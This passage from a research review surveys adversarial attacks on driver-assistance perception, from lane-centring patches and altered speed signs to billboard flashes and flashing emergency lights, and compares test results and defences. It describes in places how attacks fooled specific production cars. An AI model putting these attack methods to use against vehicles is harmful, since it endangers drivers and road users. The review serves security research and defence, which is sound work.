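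The main protection is a limit on how fast the steering can turn. With this limit, one false frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 72 km/h, so the patch has to work in many frames in a row, even as the car's drift changes the camera's view of it.

Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the time they allowed for a driver to react. In 80 scenarios taken from recorded drives, at least 97.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. They took 0.9 seconds or less on average, slightly less than the second or so that even an alert driver needs to react.

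The researchers then ran OpenPilot in a simulator, on a highway and on a local road, from 18 starting positions on each. In all 360 runs, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck. The simulated patch was 70 metres long, which would be hard to lay on a real road without attracting attention. To check that a printed patch could have the same effect, they built a miniature road, where OpenPilot's steering command was 24.5 degrees, close to the 23.4 degrees they had designed for. The effect held under 12 light levels, up to 1,210 lux, which is well below ordinary daylight.

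For the real-vehicle trials, the researchers installed OpenPilot in a Toyota Camry and placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane on a little-used dead-end road. They drove at about 45 km/h, ten times with the attack and ten times without. The car hit the boxes in all ten attack trials and in none of the others.

In these trials, the researchers put no patch on the road but fed OpenPilot false lane lines they had recorded in the simulator, in place of the network's real output. The trials therefore show that the rest of the car did not correct a false lane, but they did not test whether a real patch filmed from a moving car would produce the intended lane lines.

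The Camry's automatic emergency braking never activated. Its forward collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same false lane lines. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota set the emergency braking to act only when a collision is almost certain, to avoid unnecessary braking. The boxes may also be part of the reason, because cardboard reflects little radar. Half the impacts were also on the side of the car, so a truck straight ahead might have triggered the brakes.

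### Cruise control, emergency braking and the driver

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured more directly how much the driver and emergency braking help. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. While the car was moving, the researchers altered OpenPilot's camera images inside the computer, changing only the part that showed the vehicle in front. OpenPilot then overestimated the distance and accelerated towards that vehicle.

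This is a digital attack, and the attacker must already have malicious software in the car or access to its internal network. It is also imperceptible, and the evidence for this is better than for most such attacks. The researchers tested the altered images on 30 people, who could hardly see the changes.

In the simulator, the car travelled at 97 km/h and started 75 metres behind a slower one. The table shows how many of 1,000 runs ended in a collision under different protections. OpenPilot's own limits on its commands were also active in every run with a simulated driver.

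| Protection | Collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Driver, no emergency braking | 82.6% |
| Driver, and emergency braking that shares the attacked camera | 82.6% |
| Driver, and emergency braking with its own camera | 48.7% |

Emergency braking prevented no collisions when it relied on the attacked camera. When it had its own camera, it activated in every run, but too late for the car to stop in almost half of them, because the attack had changed the car's speed gradually.

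The figures for the driver are less certain. The simulated driver acted 2.5 seconds after a warning or after noticing something wrong, such as a large enough change in the camera image. When Zhou and colleagues disabled emergency braking and lowered the threshold for noticing an image change from 15 per cent to 1 per cent, the collision rate fell from 82.6 to 20.4 per cent, and at a threshold of 0.5 per cent there were no collisions. Most drivers never see the camera's image, so the experiment mainly shows how strongly the result depends on assumptions about the driver.

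It also bears on the objection that someone who can edit pixels already controls the car, because altering the images did more harm for this attacker than altering the commands. The researchers also sent false acceleration commands that stayed within OpenPilot's limits. With emergency braking on, these caused collisions in only 20.3 per cent of runs, because the braking system still received correct images of the vehicle ahead.

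The researchers repeated the attack in a Lexus that approached a dummy car at a set speed of 45 km/h. They had built the dummy from plastic pipe, with a picture of a car's rear on the back, and moved it with two small robots. Without the attack, the Lexus followed the dummy at a safe distance. With the attack, it hit the dummy 1.5 to 2.2 seconds after a collision warning. An alert driver might have braked in that time, though perhaps not soon enough to stop. Plastic pipe reflects little radar, so here too the car may have been less likely to detect the dummy than it would be to detect a real car in traffic.

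Adding more protections can also lead a driver and an automatic system to issue conflicting commands. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, conclude from their simulations that designers need to resolve such conflicts.

### Networks that do the whole driving task

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested Transfuser and Interfuser, two end-to-end networks without a separate tracker, in the driving simulator CARLA. In one attack, they blurred the camera images to imitate the effect of sound waves on a camera's image stabiliser. The attacker needed no knowledge of the networks.

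The table gives the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every offence. For example, a collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7.

| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| 1 in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| 1 in 4 | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Blurring one frame in 11, or about two a second, was enough to make Transfuser hit two vehicles. Interfuser did better, probably because it has an additional controller that applies fixed safety rules. These rules also made it so cautious that it ran out of time on the undisturbed route.

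The other two attacks gave erratic results. One imitated electromagnetic interference, which puts coloured strips across the image. It stopped Transfuser almost immediately when applied at full strength to every frame, but had no effect on the score when applied to one frame in four. Interfuser scored 100 in several attacked runs, which was higher than its score without an attack. The researchers used a single route of 1,130 metres, so a score can depend on where a few simulated cars happened to be. The results support the general finding that brief disturbances can cause crashes, but they are not enough to rank the attacks.

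Sahu and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise attacked images by comparing three cameras and two successive frames. It classified all 4,450 test cases correctly. However, the network was trained on examples of the same three attacks, and none of the attackers knew about it.

In some systems, simple rules stop an attack that has already fooled the network. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed visible patches in CARLA to attack three publicly available driving programs. A patch designed to stop the car worked on all three. Patches designed to steer the car out of its lane changed the direction the networks chose, but the cars stayed in their lanes.

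Two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, have rules that compare the network's direction with the direction to the next GPS point on the route and use the GPS direction if the two differ too much. When the researchers replaced the network's output with a constant left turn, the cars still kept to their lanes. When they switched off TCP's rules, the patch steered the car out of its lane. NEAT resisted the patch even without its rules, probably because of how its controller turns a planned path into steering.

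In the lane-centring study, by contrast, every simulated car crashed, probably because OpenPilot had no second source for the direction of the road. Sato and colleagues note that driver-assistance systems like it generally do not use detailed maps. The GPS rules in TCP and NEAT don't check whether the car has a good reason to stop, which would explain why the stopping attack succeeded against those programs.

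*Off the Rails* (2026) reports a similar difference between kinds of error. On recorded driving data, physical patches mainly led planning networks into frontal collisions. In a detailed test on one recording, the networks never planned a path off the road or into the wrong lane.

### Measurable signs of an attack on small vehicles

Small robot cars let researchers repeat an attack on real hardware without risk to anyone. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested cars that use one camera to follow a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. They ran ten trials for each type of attack, each with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack. They recorded how far the steering departed from normal, how long the computer took to process a frame, and how many frames it processed per second.

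| Attack | Change in steering | Processing time | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False steering commands | 0.72 | +2% | almost unchanged |
| False lane lines projected on the floor | 0.27 | −7% | changed by 4% |
| Pixel changes computed in several steps | 0.42 | +3,360% | −69% |
| Delayed or dropped frames | below 0.1 | moderate increase | −75% |

Nguyen and colleagues propose that a monitoring program could use these patterns to tell which attack is under way. The clearest pattern, the large rise in processing time, may be easy to avoid. It occurred because the attacker computed the pixel changes on the vehicle's own computer. An attacker who computed them in advance or elsewhere would not slow that computer down in this way.

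Of these attacks, only the projected lane lines required no access to the vehicle's software, and they affected little except the steering. A monitor that uses only these three measurements may have trouble distinguishing a car following a false line from one following a real bend. The vehicles also had no second sensor to check the camera against, and 2 metres per second is only 7 km/h.

### What simulators leave out

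A simulated camera is simpler than a real one. Wong and colleagues turned off lighting effects on their patches because CARLA's simulated daylight bleached the colours. Their results therefore don't show how a real camera would record the patches in sunlight. A simulator that produces a finished picture for each frame also cannot reveal weaknesses in how a real camera makes that picture, such as sensitivity to infrared light or the merging of several exposures.

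Simulated safety features can differ from real ones too. Zhou and colleagues' simulated emergency braking activated in every run when it had its own camera, while the real system in the Camry never activated. The obstacles and attacks were different, so the results are not directly comparable. But carmakers rarely publish the conditions under which their systems brake, so researchers may have to guess, and can easily make the simulated car too safe or too dangerous.

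Some test platforms now combine simulated and real parts. *MetAdv* (2025) describes one that can run attacks in a simulator, on a vehicle's computer hardware or with a real vehicle in the loop.

The most direct comparison between recorded data and real driving tested disturbances such as rain, blur and sensor noise, not attacks. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) first applied 72 kinds of disturbance to recorded camera and lidar data and measured the errors. Then, as a Volkswagen Passat drove itself along a city street at 20 km/h, they added to its live sensor data the disturbances that their computer could produce fast enough.

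The errors on recorded data poorly predicted how the car drove. On that data, artificial raindrops disturbed the camera-based steering network more than twice as much as image compression did. Yet the car completed the route with raindrops at full strength, but oversteered and failed with compression at any of the three highest strengths.

The lidar system showed the same mismatch between detections and driving failures. One kind of noise preserved 96 per cent of detections, but the car failed at every strength tested. Thinning the lidar points removed a quarter of detections and caused no failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked vehicles sometimes vanished from the car's list of objects and reappeared a moment later. This barely changes an average over all frames but can mislead the planner. They ran only about one drive for each disturbance and strength, so chance may explain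 some of the mismatches, but the mismatches occurred in both directions and with both sensors.

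## Tests on production cars and reports from public roads

Researchers can rarely inspect a production car's neural network or camera images, so they usually drive the car past an altered sign and watch the dashboard. They learn less about causes than they would in a simulator, but they test the same camera, software and safety features that people drive with.

### Demonstrations on single cars

Researchers at the automotive supplier Harman ran one of the earliest tests on a production car, described in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They had no access to the car's neural network, so they used their own classifiers to design altered speed limit signs. The perturbations were grey and could pass for wear or sun damage. They drove several laps of a test track at 30 to 70 km/h, in different positions in the lane and in changing daylight, and read the sign recognition system's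 output from the car's internal data network.

About 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The researchers had narrowed roughly 1,500 candidates to about 100 that fooled a second classifier from more than 90 per cent of viewing positions, then chosen by hand which ones to print. A patient attacker could do the same, so the 40 per cent figure is relevant to the threat, but it does not measure how likely an arbitrary altered sign is to fool a car.

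Some signs made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, and the researchers could not find out why. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than 800 metres in that time and may pass several genuine signs. The researchers counted a freeze as a successful attack, but an altered sign that the car ignored as a failed one. A study of hiding attacks would count an ignored sign as a success, so its success rates are not comparable with Harman's 40 per cent.

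Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) examined a Tesla's automatic wipers and lane recognition, among other functions. The team had full control of the Autopilot computer, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, so it knew far more about the system than a roadside attacker would. The lane recognition worked well when lines were broken or covered, but three small stickers in the middle of a lane misled it. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* reported that the car steered into the opposing lane. The Harman researchers, reviewing this work in their own paper, wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the sticker effect in real driving conditions.

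According to a plausible explanation reported by Leftlane News, a system that can find a lane from very poor markings may also accept a few stray marks as a lane.

Tesla objected to the wiper test, in which the team showed the camera a picture of water on a television screen. In a statement that Electrek quoted, the company said that drivers would not face this situation in the real world. That is a fair objection to the wiper test, but it does not apply to stickers on a road surface, which can be used without a screen.

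The security company McAfee published a test in February 2020 in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles*. A small piece of tape on a 35 mph sign made the cameras in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, read the limit as 85 mph, and both cars sped up. MIT Technology Review wrote in *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* that a passing driver would almost never notice the change. The tape was inconspicuous but not imperceptible, and the attack worked only if the driver had switched on cruise control.

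The result held for one generation of camera, made by the supplier Mobileye. McAfee's researchers could not repeat the result on Mobileye's latest camera, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape*, and the newest Teslas of the time no longer used Mobileye cameras. McAfee had told both companies in autumn 2019. Neither announced plans to fix the existing cars, although Mobileye said its more recent cameras dealt with the problem. A car sold in 2016 can easily stay in use for more than ten years, so a weakness that a supplier has removed from new products may remain on the road for years.

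### Four car models and three published attacks

Each of these demonstrations covered one product, and it was unclear whether that product was typical. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang and colleagues tested four car models from leading brands in the United States. To keep the makers anonymous, they published a list of five models, including one they had not tested. They estimate that their selection represents at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the country in 2023.

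Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had already worked in physical tests on networks the attacker could not inspect, since these seemed the most likely to fool an unknown car. One was RP2, the sticker method from Eykholt's group. Wang's group designed each attack once for each of two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered versions each of a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Not every car could read both signs, so the tests came to 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector.

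The researchers drove past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph (8 km/h), on sunny afternoons. If the car displayed the correct sign, the attack had failed.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 never succeeded. The average success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent in the papers that introduced the attacks. One of those papers reported success against a commercial car, but Wang and colleagues conclude that this result does not carry over to other products.

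The average hides the most important feature of the results, which is that each combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three. If every run had had the same 6.67 per cent chance of success, five or six combinations should have worked once or twice, and the chance of seeing none do so would have been about one in 500. Whether an attack works must therefore depend mainly on the particular car and sign. Both successful combinations involved the same car, which the researchers call C2. The average greatly understates the risk for C2, which two of the altered signs fooled every time, and probably overstates it for the other three cars.

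Neither regulators nor the manufacturer can use such an average to decide whether a given car model is safe. They would have to test that model on each type of sign it reads.

### Signs that a car remembers

While investigating why the published success rates were so much higher, Wang and colleagues found an unexpected design. They showed a car a stop sign for one second and then hid it, and the car still had the sign in memory 60 seconds later. An ordinary tracker with the settings described by Jia and colleagues would have deleted it after 60 frames, or two seconds.

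The researchers call this *spatial memorization*. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed that position or otherwise finished reacting to the sign. The design is sensible because a lorry can block the view of a stop sign just as the car gets close. Wang and colleagues found that this design is common but not universal in commercial systems.

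When a car memorises the signs it detects, an attack's frame-by-frame success rate does not determine whether the attack succeeds. Suppose a car approaches a sign over two stretches of road of equal length, and an attack never works on the first stretch but always works on the second. Its frame-by-frame success rate is 50 per cent. A hiding attack would always fail, because the car would memorise the real sign on the first stretch, while an appearing attack would always succeed, because the car would memorise the false sign on the second.

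The general case follows from the same reasoning. Let *t* be the time for which the system must detect a sign before memorising it. At speed *v*, the car covers a distance of *vt* in that time, so an approach of length *d* contains

$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

segments, each of which gives the system one opportunity to memorise the sign. Let *x* be the probability that the attack works throughout a segment, and assume for simplicity that it is the same in every segment and that the segments are independent. A hiding attack must work in all of them, while an appearing attack needs only one:

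$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m .$$

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, a hiding attack succeeds in 0.5⁵, or 3.1 per cent, of approaches. An appearing attack succeeds in 96.9 per cent, because it fails only if it fails five times in a row. To succeed in half of all approaches, *x* would have to be 87 per cent for a hiding attack and 13 per cent for an appearing attack.

Both assumptions are rough, and they err in opposite directions. Success usually varies with distance, which makes hiding the sign harder than the formula predicts for the same average, as the example with two stretches shows. But segments within one approach are not independent. If the light favors the attack in one segment, it may do so all the way to the sign, which makes hiding the sign easier than the formula predicts.

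Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to recalculate published results. In a white-box test, RP2 hid the sign 56.8 per cent of the time by the usual measure. When they required it to hide the sign in every segment of the approach, its success rate fell to 6.6 per cent. An independent 56.8 per cent chance of success in each of five segments would give a similar figure, 0.568⁵ or 5.9 per cent.

For hiding attacks transferred from one public network to another, the recalculated success rate was about 13 per cent. The new measure also changed which attacks looked most effective. One earlier paper proposed both a hiding and an appearing attack. Under the old measure, the hiding attack could look easier, but at system level it was much harder.

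Some refinements that had raised success by more than 20 percentage points changed it by only about one point once memory was taken into account. This can happen because, under the formula, doubling *x* from 20 to 40 per cent with five segments raises the success of a hiding attack only from 0.03 to 1 per cent.

### Whether memory explains the resistance

Memory makes hiding attacks harder, but the measurements don't show that it was the main reason these cars resisted them. C1 showed no such memory and still resisted all six altered signs, while C2, the only car fooled by any of the attacks, does have it. With only four cars tested, this could be coincidence, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if memory were the main protection.

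A simpler explanation is that most of the altered signs had little effect on the cars' networks. The attackers designed the signs using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and a carmaker's network may differ from both in structure and training data. Pavlitska and colleagues found that attacks that worked well on the usual test networks often failed on others. If *x* is close to zero, a hiding attack fails with or without memory. The researchers could not tell the two explanations apart, because they saw only what the cars displayed.

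For a car that remembers signs, a failed hiding attack at 5 mph is also weak evidence that the same attack would fail at normal speed, because a slower approach gives the car more chances to memorise the sign. Suppose a system needs half a second to memorise a sign and can recognise it from 27 metres away. The approach then contains about 24 half-second segments at 5 mph, but only four at 30 mph. An attack with a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each segment would succeed in 8 per cent of approaches at 5 mph and 66 per cent at 30 mph. These numbers are illustrative, and higher speed may also blur the camera image and weaken the attack. The two signs that fooled C2 did so at 5 mph, so they must have hidden the real sign almost without interruption.

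Three runs are also very few. An attack with a true success rate of 71 per cent would fail in all three runs about once in 40 such tests, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for zero successes in three runs extends from 0 to about 71 per cent. The evidence for C1 is stronger, because the attacks failed in all 18 runs. If its six altered signs had the same true success rate, the upper limit would be about 19 per cent.

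Finally, the tests covered only printed attacks in bright sunshine, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. They did not cover dusk, night or rain, or imperceptible attacks that use infrared light or pulsed lamps. Zimmer and colleagues' infrared lamp, for example, works best in dim light, so a test on a sunny afternoon is a poor way to check whether a car is vulnerable to it.

### False signs

If a car memorises what it detects, appearing attacks should work better than hiding attacks. The results of a later test on two production cars from leading brands are consistent with this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, researchers tested the posters described earlier, which look to people like odd pictures rather than signs. They drove past each poster ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either straight ahead or off to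 the side, while a passenger watched the car's displays. A false 5 km/h limit or a false warning of children crossing appeared in 97 per cent of runs.

The researchers knew that the car kept signs in memory, so after each run they moved it away until the memory had cleared. Otherwise, a sign stored during one run could have counted as a success in the next.

The gap between 97 and 6.67 per cent may not be due to the type of attack alone, because the cars, the signs and the methods of designing the attacks also differed. The 97 per cent figure may partly reflect two cars that are easy to fool. A cleaner test would use the same method to design a hiding attack and an appearing attack, then try both on the same car.

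A car that displays a false speed limit does not necessarily act on it. The same group tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, with a stop sign. The simulated car stopped for the new poster in all ten runs but never for any of three older designs. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to distance, since the detector recognised the older posters only when the car was too close to react in time.

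In *Phantom of the ADAS*, presented in 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed a picture of a stop sign for 125 milliseconds within an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. They also made a Tesla brake by projecting a picture of a pedestrian onto the road.

At 30 frames a second, 125 milliseconds is about four frames. The tracker settings given by Jia and colleagues require six frames before the system accepts a new object, so a system with those settings would probably have ignored the billboard. A car that requires fewer frames brakes sooner for a child who runs into the road, but it is also more likely to brake for a picture that appears for an eighth of a second.

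A driver watching the road would probably miss so short a flash, though someone looking straight at the billboard might well see it. Tests with viewers would be needed to confirm this.

The network correctly recognized the stop sign in the advertisement, but the car failed to tell a flat picture from a real object. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and brakes for what the camera detects even if the radar and ultrasonic sensors detect nothing there. More training on altered signs would not necessarily help, because this sign was not altered.

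The same weakness exists with printed advertisements. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) studied the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on device that warns the driver but does not control the car. *MobilBye* (2019), as its title suggests, had earlier targeted the same device by spoofing its camera. Nassi's group first projected road signs in the wrong colours, then projected signs onto the leaves of a tree. The device accepted all of them as real, so neither the colour nor the surroundings seem to have mattered.

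The researchers then attached a lottery advertisement to the back of a car to imitate one on a bus. They had changed one of the winning numbers from 35 to 30 because the device does not recognise limits of 35 km/h. The device displayed a 30 km/h limit and also a 50 km/h limit, which the researchers traced to another winning number in the original advertisement. An ordinary lottery advertisement could therefore have caused the second error without an attacker.

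### Accidental errors on public roads

Drivers have encountered such look-alikes outside experiments. Nassi and colleagues mention a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and stopped, and another that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and tried to slow down. Public object detectors also mistake people in bus advertisements for pedestrians.

These unintended cases are useful to testers because they show that a picture can set off a false detection in ordinary traffic, and they are free to collect. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because people are more likely to post amusing mistakes online, such as a car stopping for a burger restaurant, than dull ones.

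Missed detections are more serious and harder to explain. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) cites 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated the crashes. Feldman and colleagues say driver distraction has already emerged as a primary cause, but they wanted to know whether flashing emergency lights had also affected the cameras.

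Researchers parked a car fitted with emergency lights in front of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and recorded 30 seconds of video through the Tesla's front camera. With the lights off, publicly available object detectors recognised the parked car with a steady confidence above 0.9. With the lights flashing, their confidence rose and fell with the flashes, and for three of the detectors it sometimes dropped below 0.4. A system that ignores detections below 0.5, for example, would repeatedly drop the parked car from its list of objects.

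Flashing lights disturb the detector by causing lens flare, stray light that scatters inside the camera and changes the brightness of the picture from frame to frame. The effect appeared with the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems and was most disruptive in the dark. Adding a tracker did not solve the problem, because trackers bridge short gaps in detection, while the lights disturb the detector for as long as the car approaches.

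The experiment makes it plausible that flare contributed to the crashes, but does not prove it. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detector and ran public ones on Tesla's video. The test set-up also determined the distance to the parked car, whereas a driver on a motorway approaches one at speed.

NHTSA's reply to the researchers is better evidence that the general problem exists on real roads. The agency wrote that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights in certain circumstances. Tesla replied that its programme for reporting software flaws did not cover adversarial changes to the environment.

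In its answer, Tesla treats the matter as an attack, but the 16 crashes were accidents. Feldman and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the same lights on purpose, and a fix would protect against both accidents and attacks.

### Deliberate attacks and missing evidence

It is unclear whether anyone has attacked a car's perception on a public road with intent to harm. In 2020 Nassi's group wrote, in a passage reproduced by Security Affairs, that such attacks had "not yet been encountered in the wild". That statement was more than six years old in December 2026 and does not cover what has happened since. The later studies of production cars base their evidence on attacks that researchers staged and on accidental errors.

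Nassi's group attributed the absence of attacks to the risk of getting caught, since someone who puts stickers on a sign has to go there, may be seen and leaves evidence. A hacked billboard or a projector on a drone removes much of that risk. Two other reasons to expect few attacks are that most of the altered signs in Wang and colleagues' tests had no effect, and that a person who simply wants to cause a crash has cruder, more reliable methods.

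But the absence of known cases is only as informative as the chance of recognising one. Suppose investigators would identify any given attack with probability *q*. After *n* attacks, the probability that they have identified none is

$$(1-q)^n .$$

If *q* is 2 per cent, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of 50 attacks would be identified. If *q* is 50 per cent, at least one of ten attacks would almost certainly be identified. Nobody has measured *q*, but it must differ greatly between types of attack. Tape on a speed limit sign stays there for the next person to photograph, but an infrared lamp leaves nothing on the sign once it is switched off, and a billboard returns to its normal advertisement.

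The car's own data may not help much in identifying an attack. If the system detected a false stop sign, its log will contain a stop sign, just as it would for a real one. An attack that hid a real sign will leave no entry for the sign, and neither will an ordinary miss. An investigator would need the camera images, and the rules for data recording determine whether a car has to keep them.

If a car brakes for a false sign that it stored in memory 20 seconds earlier, a recording of the last five seconds before the crash will show an empty roadside, and the braking would look like a software fault.

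Witnesses can add little to a report when the perturbation is invisible. A driver who sees the car run an intact stop sign will reasonably blame the car. Often the driver will brake or take over the steering in time, so there is no crash and probably no report. If there is a crash, the driver's inattention may be a true explanation that satisfies the authorities, who then have less reason to ask why the camera failed.

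Investigators could try to repeat the event with the same type of car at the same place. That works for a sticker or an advertisement that happened to fool the camera, but only if the test car has the same camera and software as the one that crashed. McAfee's tape fooled one version of Mobileye's camera but not the next, so a test with a newer car could have led investigators to wrongly rule out the sign as the cause.

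## Controlled tests of defences

Investigators may never recognise an attack on a car's perception, so carmakers have good reason to stop attacks from working. They can act at each stage from the lens to the planner, by filtering the light, checking the image, training the network differently, or comparing its output with earlier frames, other sensors and a map. Many published defences did well in their designers' tests but failed soon afterwards when other researchers attacked them.

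### Why many defences failed later

Most white-box attacks use the network's gradient, which measures how the error changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. The attacker changes every pixel in the direction that raises the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the network more robust. Suppose it rounds each pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. Images that fool the network still exist, but the usual gradient-based search no longer finds them.

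Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference whose developers claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. To get past a step like rounding, they ran the image through the whole defence but calculated the gradient as if rounding had changed nothing, which is nearly true. For defences that alter the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

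Designers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected 13 recent defences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test, and broke every one at least in part. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of test cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

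Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a defence merely hides the gradient. One sign is that a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack, as happened with the forecasting model TimeMoE. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence with none of these signs may still be weak.

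Weak attacks also make ordinary networks look robust. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) reports that a single-step gradient attack did only modest harm to three networks that read German traffic signs. An attack with the same per-pixel limit but many small steps roughly halved the accuracy of one of them.

A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every attack within its limits. However, in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) could certify only 60 per cent of German test signs against small stickers, using up to 666 network runs per image. For any other defence, test results are convincing only if the testers knew how the defence worked and attacked all of it.

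### Optical filters

An infrared filter in front of the sensor holds up unusually well against adaptive attackers, because knowing about the filter does not help them get infrared light through it. They would have to switch to visible light, stickers or posters, which the filter does not stop.

An infrared filter worsens a camera's vision at night. If infrared supplied a third of the light the sensor records at night, a camera with a filter would need a 50% longer exposure to get an equally bright picture, and longer exposures blur moving objects. Zimmer and colleagues add that infrared helps cameras detect lane markings. They cite other work for these drawbacks and did not measure how much a filter would reduce detection of pedestrians or lanes. A carmaker would need to know this before deciding whether to use one.

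Some security cameras move their infrared filter aside after dark to see better. In a car, this would remove the protection just when the infrared lamp works best. New sensors that keep colours accurate without losing infrared sensitivity at night may eventually ease this conflict. Zimmer and colleagues also tried putting infrared-absorbing film on the sign, but this made the sign harder to recognise in ordinary light.

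### Checking and cleaning the image

Software can check a recorded image for signs of an attack. Zimmer and colleagues tested infrared patterns that add many small shapes and edges to a traffic sign, which normally has few. Their detector uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose network that outlines the shapes in an image, and raises an alarm if the number of shapes exceeds a set limit.

They report the result as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, *R*, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm:

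$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} .$$

With a stationary camera, the detector caught about 98 per cent of attacked images and raised no false alarms, for an F1 score of 99 per cent. From a moving car, it caught about 75 per cent of attacked images and raised false alarms on about 3 per cent of ordinary ones, and its F1 score fell to 85 per cent. Small, distant signs are harder to divide into shapes.

The F1 score is less impressive than it looks, because most of the test images showed an attack (1,158 of 1,634 in the moving test). A detector that raised an alarm for every image would have a precision of 71 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 score of 83 per cent. The real detector is far better, because it raises no alarm for most ordinary signs, but the F1 score hardly reflects this. At 30 frames a second, even a false alarm rate of 3 per cent would mean about one false alarm a second, so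 a car would have to wait for several alarms before reacting.

Zimmer and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds using the same images they report results on. The best threshold was 22 shapes for the stationary camera and 9 for the moving car, so a car would probably have to adjust the threshold as it approached a sign. They did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and designs a pattern with fewer, larger shapes. They also do not report the processing time for Segment Anything.

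Other software is designed to remove the perturbation. Smoothing replaces each pixel with a typical value from its surroundings. In simulated near-darkness, it reduced the success rate of the infrared attack from 95 per cent to between 62 and 68 per cent, and lowered accuracy on ordinary signs by 2 to 3 percentage points. The attack patterns were designed to fool the classifier without smoothing, so an attacker who accounted for smoothing would probably succeed more often.

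Cleaning an image can also help against one attack and hurt against another. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested nine simple defences on German and US signs and found that each made at least one case worse. Compressing the image raised one network's accuracy on signs with printed patches by 8.7 points but lowered it on signs with artificial shadows by 11.8 points. Randomly resizing the image lowered the same network's accuracy on unaltered signs by 22 points.

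The exact figures need checking. For five defences, this paper lists changes in accuracy on shadowed signs for a network called Swin-T. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) lists the same five values, to two decimal places, for a different network, ViT-small. Such a match is very unlikely, so at least one table probably contains an error.

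### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the network itself. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\lVert d\rVert \le e} L\big(f_w(x_i+d),\,y_i\big) .$$

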